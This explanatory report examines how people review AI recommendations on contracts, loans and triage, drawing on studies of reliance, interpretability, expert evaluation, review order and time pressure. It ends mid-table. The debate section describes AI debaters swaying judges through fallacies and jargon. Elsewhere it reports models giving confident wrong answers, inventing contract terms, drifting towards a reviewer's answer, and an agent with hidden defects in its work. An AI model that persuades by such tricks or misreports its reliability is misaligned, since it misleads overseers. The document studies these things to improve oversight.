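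1. Write a memo in up to 75 minutes that combines five legal sources into one rule. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Answer six questions about the sources in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. Apply the rule to a client's situation in up to 60 minutes, without AI.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

The students with early access to AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Their comprehension of the material afterwards was no worse, though the researchers had expected it to be, and they wrote better second memos without AI.

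A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that students without AI may not have had time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources were only 12 pages long. These students had used about 69 of their 75 minutes on average, and the time limit had seemed adequate in earlier testing. But he acknowledged that the researchers didn't know how the students had divided their time between reading and writing. AI might therefore help less when people have no time limit.

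In the final revision, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones tended to get worse. This suggests that a lawyer who accepts an AI's edits to a good contract could make it worse. But all the students used AI at this stage, so the trial can't show how much the memos would have changed without it. Some of the pattern could also come from chance in the grading, because a memo that got a high grade by luck would tend to score lower the second time even if its quality stayed the same.

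The trial offers some support for letting a manager use AI to understand an unfamiliar contract, but it is poor evidence for letting him approve the contract after reading only the summary. This is because the students had the sources and wrote about them, and the trial did not test whether they would notice if the AI's answers left out an important exception.

### Better legal work with newer tools

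In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on realistic legal tasks: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that 127 law students each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included drafting a contract, analysing a complaint and writing to a client.

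Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130% where the gains were statistically significant. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial with GPT-4, found large gains in speed but only small and inconsistent gains in quality.

These trials are good evidence that people with legal training can produce better work with AI. The results apply to the lawyer who receives a referred contract, and perhaps to one who writes the company's list of acceptable terms. They are of little use in judging the manager's approval, because someone can produce a better contract with an AI tool without being able to tell which of its suggestions are wrong.

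### Lay people's trust in AI legal advice

People without legal training may be willing to act on an AI's advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) report three experiments with 288 people in the UK. Participants read advice from lawyers and from a language model on questions of traffic, planning and property law, such as what to do about a neighbour who seemed about to demolish his house without permission.

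When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. A second experiment produced the same result. In the third, people could distinguish the two kinds of advice better than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on being unable to tell them apart.

This applies only partly to contracts. The purchasing manager knows that his summary comes from an AI, whereas the preference appeared when people didn't know who had written the advice. The experiments also measured how willing people said they were to act on the advice, not whether they could recognise bad advice. But they suggest that an AI's legal writing can persuade lay readers without a label that makes it seem authoritative.

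Legal training may make people more sceptical. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents as more correct when they were labelled as human-written. This scepticism may not improve their judgement, because a label is no evidence of whether a particular clause is right. A lawyer with this bias could reject a sound edit that a manager would have accepted.

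Familiarity may also increase trust. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the public, found that regular users were more likely to trust a model's information in every area the survey covered, including legal matters. A manager who uses a contract tool every week might come to trust it more, although it may instead be that people who already trust AI use it more.

A business manager can't safely rely on the tool's confidence score, because a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a test of AI models on Indian law, puts wrong answers with a confidence score of 9 or more in a separate category. One question depended on a requirement to give 30 days' written notice. A confident answer that invented a seven-day period would look just as plausible to a manager who didn't know the statute.

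*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied what people on Reddit said about using AI-generated legal advice, and describes how other users sometimes point out errors and challenge overconfident guidance. A company's contracts are usually confidential, so its manager needs a lawyer or an experienced colleague to do this instead.

### Law professors who preferred AI answers

A lawyer who reviews a contract may not be a better judge of it than the AI. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American professors who teach contract law wrote short answers to questions that students might ask after class. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

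When the professors compared a person's answer with an AI's, they chose the AI's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. All the judges preferred the AI's answers overall, and those who wrote the best answers themselves were no more likely than the others to choose a human's.

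The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and were not supposed to do any research. Longer answers tended to win, although style and length explained only part of the AI's advantage. The judges chose the answer they preferred instead of marking answers right or wrong. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

The results carry over to a manager who asks what a liability cap is or how courts treat penalty clauses, which an AI may explain as well as a good lawyer answering in a hurry. They carry over poorly to reviewing a 48-page contract, where the difficulty is finding the six provisions that matter and working out how they interact. NotebookLM did no better than plain Gemini despite having access to the course textbook, even on questions the textbook could answer, so giving a system the right document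 doesn't guarantee that it will use it well.

### What a weaker reviewer can add to a stronger system

Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018) describes a test in which LawGeex's software outperformed 20 experienced lawyers at reviewing five confidentiality agreements. In a more recent drafting study described by LawNext, lawyers with an average of ten years' experience produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best AI tool. In high-risk tasks, 83% of the drafts from specialised legal AI tools warned of the risk, while none of the lawyers' drafts did. The lawyers were better at understanding what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions.

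A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still improve the result if he makes different mistakes. This may be why the students who reviewed court files slightly outperformed an AI that was more accurate than they were. But the more accurate the system, the fewer wrong overrides a reviewer can make before he does more harm than good. If a tool is wrong about 5 contracts in 100, a manager who catches 40% of its errors corrects two. He makes the result worse if he also overturns more than two of the 95 correct answers, assuming that all mistakes are equally serious.

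Managers will find it hard to stay within that limit unless they override the tool only on facts they know, such as the agreed price, and refer legal doubts to a lawyer. Suppose a manager has doubts about 12 contracts, two of which have real problems. If he rewrites all 12, he may fix those two and damage the other ten. If he refers them, the lawyer can fix both, and the main drawback is the time spent reading ten sound contracts.

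This works only if the lawyer reads the contract. In the liability example, a lawyer who was given the summary and asked "Is a cap of 12 months' fees all right?" could reasonably say yes. She would need the whole contract, and it would help her to know that her company stores the clinics' only copy of the records.

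## What an approver can check without being able to make the decision

A purchasing manager gains little from an AI tool if he still sends every contract to a lawyer, so he has to settle some doubts himself. A loan adviser who sees a red light and a nurse who sees a suggested urgency level have to do the same. Researchers disagree about what would justify their reliance on the system.

### Models that people can follow

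In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should be able to follow the model itself. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Explanation tools such as LIME only approximate what a black box does. If a tool matches the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

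Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

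A judge could check these facts in a minute. She could also see that the rules leave out how serious the current crime is, and allow for that herself. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model, one that people can follow, performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this rule that requires the organisation to prove that no such model exists, and says that few black boxes would probably pass. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

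The proposal suits lending, where the data are mostly figures in a table. The German bank's traffic light already follows fixed rules that the bank could show its advisers, although the outside credit score would stay secret. The proposal suits contract review much less, because nobody has a short set of rules that can summarise a 48-page contract. In medicine, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of the decisions they make with it.

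### A record of reliable results

Others, including the philosopher Alex John London in the case of medicine, think good test results can justify relying on a system nobody can understand. As *Putting explainable AI in context* reports, he points out that doctors often have only partial knowledge of causes, and he thinks patients suffer when people put explanations ahead of careful testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

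*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a program that explains a black box may be just as hard to inspect as the black box itself. Durán and Jongsma would instead base trust on signs that the system usually gets good results, an approach they call computational reliabilism. These signs include tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on one questionable assumption, a history of successful use, and experts' judgement. Insight into the system's workings can contribute, but they don't think it is enough alone.

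*From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, explains that this approach tolerates occasional errors if the system is reliable overall. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing a system, but an approver signs one case at a time. If a system is right 95% of the time, she has a good reason to rely on it in general, but she still doesn't know whether it is right about the man with the severance payment. Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment system, differed between hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

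Even a trustworthy prediction may not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both doctors could believe the prediction and put safety first.

A well-known pneumonia model shows where the two camps differ. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Someone who could see how the model used asthma in its predictions would have noticed the oddity, which supports Rudin. But the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been using it to decide who needed intensive care. To avoid that, a nurse has to know what the model predicts and which treatment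 the prediction applies to, which is much less than knowing how the model calculates it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. So an unexplained system is easier to justify when a competent person makes the decision.

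### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that reviewing individual cases is the wrong safeguard. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies call for. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also argues that promises of oversight make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them.

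He doubts that more understanding would fix this. He cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and an experiment in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at detecting and correcting its errors. That experiment is a problem for Rudin if she hopes approvers will catch mistakes, but it doesn't affect her point that simple models are easier for their builders to test and repair.

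Green would require a government agency to justify a system in writing before using it, by showing that the system suits the decision and that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. The system's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy system could make routine decisions mostly or entirely alone. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, with the system's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

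Voters don't approve a private bank's models, but the bank could still write the justification and test whether its advisers' approvals help. Some later evidence on reviewers is less negative than Green's. For instance, the law students who checked court files with AI corrected most of its mistakes.

An approver can check the facts and sources behind a prediction, and some of these checks are easy. An adviser who can't estimate the risk of default can still see that the customer's income figure is wrong. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible if the approver has to judge the whole prediction.

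An organisation could follow all three approaches by choosing the simplest model that performs well, testing it, and justifying its use in advance. People other than the approver do most of that work, so she needs a way to decide how much to trust what they give her.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the two experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise, their interests, their track records, and agreement from other experts. All five have counterparts for an AI system.

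Goldman separates statements that a novice can check from those only an expert can assess, and an AI's explanation can contain both. If a loan tool reports that a customer has had no income for ten months and that this doubles his risk of default, the adviser can check the income but not whether the risk doubles. A novice can also notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. An approver should likewise give a language model's fluent explanation credit only for what she can check.

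Human experts have degrees and licences, while an AI system may have a validation report or a regulator's clearance. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews about a tool for ruling out heart disease. Ten of 11 health professionals and 14 of 20 patients named validity as a condition for trusting its results. Eight patients would trust it if their doctor did, and five professionals thought it important that colleagues trusted and used it. Three patients felt that the tool could support their trust in the doctor. If the doctor trusts the tool because colleagues do, and the patient trusts the doctor because the tool agrees, perhaps none of them has seen a test of the tool.

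Financial interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model's maker profits from selling it, so an approver should ask who measured the advertised accuracy. The approver's employer also has financial interests. A lending model designed to maximise the bank's profit may recommend a loan that the customer would be better off without.

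Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can use them because some answers become easy to check later, even for someone who couldn't judge them when they were given. It takes an expert to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, an adviser who can't predict whether a borrower will default can look up two years later whether they did.

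Track records are easier to get for AI than for people. A bank can run its model on 1,000 past cases, which a juror can't do with an expert witness. The records still have gaps, because nobody finds out whether refused borrowers would have repaid, and a missed contract clause may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. An update can also change a system enough to make its old record misleading.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing experts in ways like these reliably leads novices to better-justified judgements. The objection is stronger when the novice knows nothing about the question, but approvers usually know something about the case that they can compare with the system's output.

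### When a second model agrees

Agreement is the easiest of the five to get from AI, because a manager can paste the contract into a second model. It may also be worth very little. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A thousand followers who agree with him provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Followers who sometimes disagree don't help either, if they are just as likely to repeat his false beliefs as his true ones. For a second opinion to add anything, this has to hold:

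*P*(second agrees | first is right) > *P*(second agrees | first is wrong)

The agreement is stronger evidence when the first probability is larger relative to the second. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 900 right. Compare a scenario where their mistakes are independent with one where 80 of each model's 100 mistakes are on the same questions.

| | Independent mistakes | 80 shared mistakes |
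|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| They disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 91.7% |

If two models make mistakes independently, their agreement raises the chance that the first model is right from 90% to almost 99%. If they share most of their mistakes, agreement raises that chance to less than 92%. Models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text, or because the manager gave both the same incomplete contract.

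Disagreement is more useful because, in both scenarios, the first model is wrong in half of the cases where the two disagree, compared with a tenth of all cases. That is a good reason to look more closely or escalate. But disagreement exposes only 20 of the first model's 100 errors when the models share mistakes, compared with 90 when their mistakes are independent.

Agreement among human experts also doesn't always add evidence. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 experienced practitioners predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, such as a web page, on real users. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 tests. The paper attributes this to shared errors, but 15 people guessing independently would do no better, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation. It does show that a majority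 vote can't supply knowledge that none of the voters has.

### Six questions about the case

Goldman's evidence mostly concerns the system in general. The approver can also ask six questions about the recommendation in front of her:

1. Are the inputs true? If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 10% of forms with ten. Nobody can check all 20,000 variables in a model like the Chinese lender's, so the approver should start with those that the system lists as most important.
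2. Is this an unusual case for the system? Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. A doctor couldn't see this in a diagnosis, but she might know that her hospital has just bought different machines.
3. Do its reasons contradict each other? In the microloan experiment, contradictory reasons helped evaluators choose the right cases to override.
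4. Does the cited source say what the system claims? The approver has to follow definitions and exceptions too, since the summary of the liability cap matched the clause it came from and was still misleading.
5. What is its measured record on such cases? A good overall record can hide poor results for a small group, and a record based on only a few similar cases proves little.
6. Can the decision be undone? The answer helps the approver decide how much doubt should make her stop. She should ask this about waiting too, because a delay can also do permanent harm.

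The table applies these questions to three invented cases. A self-employed carpenter wants a loan for a van, and the light is red. A triage tool suggests level 4 for a woman of 70 with abdominal pain. An AI summary describes a supplier's contract as a one-year deal with no unusual terms.

| Question | Loan | Patient | Contract | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs true? | Compare his recorded income with his accounts | Repeat a blood pressure reading that doesn't fit how she looks | Check that the tool received every annex and the latest draft | The system gives a true fact the wrong weight |
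| Is the case unusual? | He was ill for half of last year | She takes medicine that can hide a fast heartbeat | Foreign law governs the contract | The system handles an ordinary-looking case badly |
| Do its reasons conflict? | Most of the listed factors favour him | The explanation lists very low blood pressure | One note mentions a deadline for stopping renewal | Consistent reasons support a wrong answer |
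| Does the source support the claim? | Open the credit record behind "missed payment" | Open the record behind "no earlier operations" | Read the clause on duration and look up its defined terms | The tool leaves out something important, or the source is wrong |
| What is its record? | Ask how well it predicts default among the self-employed | Ask how many older patients at level 4 later needed urgent care | Ask how often it missed renewal terms in past contracts | This case is an exception, or nobody recorded past mistakes |
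| Can the decision be undone? | He can reapply, but may lose the van | Staff can reassess her, but internal bleeding may not wait | The company may have no way out after signing | All errors, since it only shows what a mistake would cost |

An approver who finds a problem through one of these checks can rarely tell from it what the right decision is. If the carpenter's income is wrong, the adviser should correct it and run the system again instead of guessing what the light would have been.

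A recommendation can also pass every check and still be wrong. The carpenter might have repaid the loan even if his accounts are accurate, the reasons for refusing him are consistent, and the model is good at predicting default among the self-employed. The adviser also can't tell from this one case whether the system refuses too many people like him.

An adviser can answer some of the questions only if the organisation helps. It has to tell her roughly what the system covers, so that she can recognise an unusual case, and it has to keep a record of the system's errors. Nobody has tested the six questions together, so an organisation that adopts them should check whether they help its own staff.

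### Judging an argument between two AI models

These checks are weakest against an omission that the approver has no reason to suspect. A second model might find it if asked to look for flaws in the first model's answer instead of giving its own verdict. AI safety researchers study a similar arrangement called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The aim is to supervise systems that have more knowledge than the people who judge them.

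*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which non-experts made 507 judgements. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

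Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before and 53 after. With a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

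When a single AI argued for one answer, participants' accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). That AI defended the false answer in half of the sessions. A decent contract tool is right far more often, so a manager who followed his tool would do better than these participants. The result is more relevant to the cases where his tool is wrong, because people who heard only one side had trouble telling a good argument from a bad one.

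Weaker AI models were not reliable substitutes for the human judge. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, though that drop could have been due to chance.

People's existing beliefs also affect how much they learn from a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among those with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics. A loan officer who distrusts an industry might learn little from a good argument for lending to it.

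Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Debate between AI models helped when the models could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A manager who hasn't read a 48-page contract is closer to the first situation. A triage nurse is in nearly the opposite position, because she can see the patient and the models can't.

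Debates can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical tricks: fallacies, jargon, extra length, or reliance on information the reader had seen first. The tricks moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Each trick seemed to have a similar effect, but there were too few participants to confirm this for any one of them.

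Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. But they also told the debaters not to invent facts, so a model that makes up a clause could do more damage if the manager doesn't look for it in the contract.

A company could have one model argue for signing a contract and another argue against it, and require both to cite clauses. Pointing out an automatic renewal in an annex would help the opposing model's case, and the manager could find and read that clause himself. But the results of such debates are so far too weak for him to sign just because one side sounded more convincing. If the argument depends on what a clause means, he should send the contract to a lawyer, along with the clauses each model cited.

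## How to arrange the review: order, information, time and escalation

A manager needs the full contract and enough time to look up its defined terms. To settle a legal doubt, he needs a lawyer who will answer him. His company decides whether he has these, and whether he sees the AI's summary before or after forming his own view.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

One common proposal is to have approvers record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they think about the case instead of only asking whether the recommendation looks plausible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support. In this online study, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others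 used designs that pushed them to think first, for example by making them answer or wait before the suggestion appeared. When the AI was wrong, 48% of answers followed it under these designs, compared with 64% when participants just saw the suggestion and explanation.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with these designs (57%) as without them (56%). Participants did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right, by about five points on these averages. The designs therefore reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance.

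Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by asking lay people to judge whether defendants were guilty, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, participants gave more accurate verdicts if they decided first. This result follows partly from the design, because the AI could not have influenced those verdicts. The witness testimony in each case also pointed in one direction, so participants needed no special skill to reach a sound verdict.

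### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tried the same idea in a trial of 48 people with medical training, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The others listened and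 answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the proposal.

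The participants who answered first often gave up a good answer. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly during the experiment, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's recommendation. But their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

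A real malfunction might be subtler than this one, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine as well as a recording. Still, other studies of trained people give similar reasons for caution. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38.

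In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors a language model to help with complex written cases. The doctors scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75%.

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently, but when it received the doctor's answer along with the case, its analysis seemed to drift towards that answer. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the approver's answer from the model as well.

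### What a first judgement is worth

A first judgement protects an approver only if it is reasonably good and she is willing to stand by it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment with 27 people. When participants' first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least confident and 36% of the time if they were most confident. A non-expert who is honest about her limits will therefore usually adopt the AI's answer, even when she first disagreed with it.

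Berger and colleagues propose that a reviewer and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement, so the reviewer doesn't have to choose between her answer and the AI's. The researchers simulated this by recombining decisions from their ten datasets, and it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The arrangement was less accurate than AI advice with explanations in a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

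A calculation shows why skill matters so much here. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the expert who settles disagreements is right in 90%, and everyone's mistakes are independent.

| First reviewer's accuracy | Cases that go to the expert | Errors among cases where reviewer and AI agree | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| 70% | 38% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 26% | 3% | 95% |

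A first reviewer who is right half the time adds nothing, because the expert receives a random half of the cases. The organisation could get the same 85% by tossing a coin to decide which cases to send. Real reviewers also make some of the same mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

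It may be better to ask a non-expert to record only what she can judge. Before seeing the AI's recommendation, a bank adviser could note any break in the customer's income and the reason for it. A triage nurse could note how the patient looks and moves, and a purchasing manager could note the price and duration he agreed. The closest test is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where some people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. They didn't rely too much on the AI, as people who saw its answers did, but they were about as accurate as people with no help. Notes like these may therefore do little to improve accuracy unless somebody compares them with the recommendation.

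### How much of the output to show

Dreyfuss and Hoong randomised the form of the signal given to loan specialists, who did better with a simple signal than with an exact risk score. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions and earned ten cents for every correct decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
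| The AI's estimated chance of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 67% |

Showing the exact score was not significantly better than using no AI. Only the threshold of 50 made a clear difference, so a bank can't assume that a traffic light will help wherever its threshold is set. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the threshold should be roughly the score at which someone who knew nothing else would switch from refusing to lending. This was 50% in the experiment because both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns, the threshold should be about 80%, and a light that turned green at 50% would encourage advisers to make loans that lose money on average.

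Even with the best signal, specialists were eight percentage points less accurate than the AI, which was right 82% of the time. A simple signal also doesn't show whether a case was close. Some American mortgage systems add a "Refer" result for this reason, much like the German yellow light.

Approvers need to see the underlying data if they are to find errors in it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied people who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Participants checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although careful people might have chosen better anyway. A bank would probably achieve more by telling its advisers which customers the system misjudges than by reminding them that they are responsible for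 the decision.

Some evidence should also reach the approver without passing through the AI tool. If the tool selects every passage the manager reads, he cannot notice a missing annex. He needs the supplier's original files and the emails in which he agreed the terms. An adviser needs to talk to the customer or see the customer's documents. Since every extra document takes time, it makes sense to start by checking the one or two facts that would change the decision if they were wrong.

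### Minutes per case

Managers can work out in advance whether a review is possible. Suppose a bank's risk analyst has six hours for reviews in an eight-hour shift, after breaks, calls and meetings. One file in ten is difficult and takes her 20 minutes.

| Files per shift | Average time per file | Time left for each ordinary file |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| 60 | 6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
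| 90 | 4 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 120 | 3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 180 | 2 minutes | None |

The average is misleading because difficult files take up so much of the shift. In a queue of 180 files, the difficult ones fill the whole shift. If an ordinary review takes five minutes, the analyst can handle about 55 files per shift, so the bank needs almost four more hours of reviewing time for a queue of 90. Otherwise, she will have to give difficult files less attention or sign ordinary ones almost unread, as in the extreme case of Cigna's 1.2-second denials.

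The bank has to measure how long its own reviews take, because published times vary too much to use instead. Specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study took about 43 seconds for a simplified application with the best signal, while doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took more than ten minutes per case.

People rely more on the system when they are short of time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants followed a face-recognition system most when they had the least time. This improved their results because the system was better at the task than they were. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but it made too few errors to settle that point. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts abandoned right answers about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

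Full checking can also take more time than it saves. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who imagines an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time spent checking with the time lost to missed errors. In its example, a draft has nine figures that take three minutes each to check, and a missed error wastes ten hours, so full checking is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

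The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, so it doesn't show how people would behave. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If people's checks also have diminishing returns, a hurried approver should at least make the most informative check on every file.

### Long runs without a mistake

More time doesn't solve boredom. If a system is wrong about one file in 1,000, an analyst who reviews 55 files a day will see an error about once every 18 working days. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that people become much more likely to miss a target as it becomes rarer. Researchers have found this effect in radiologists and airport security staff, and have struggled to reduce it.

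Seeing an AI fail seems to make reviewers more careful only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. In tasks immediately after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a single correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an email about last month's error won't keep reviewers alert for long. Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident.

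According to American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week and occasionally bringing in outside reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with deliberate pauses at important steps and training in recognising fatigue. These ideas are plausible but largely untested as ways to catch AI errors. A drawback of rotation is that newcomers don't know where the system tends to fail.

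Another option is to concentrate attention on the files most likely to contain errors. Suppose ten of 1,000 files contain an error, and the bank can identify 100 files that include eight of them. An analyst who examines those 100 closely will find errors in 8% of them instead of 1%, which makes it much easier to concentrate. The other two errors are in the 900 files that get a lighter look.

### Three reasons to escalate

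Approvers can escalate because a case meets a fixed rule, because they have doubts, or because the system reports that it is uncertain.

| Reason | What the approver has to recognise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
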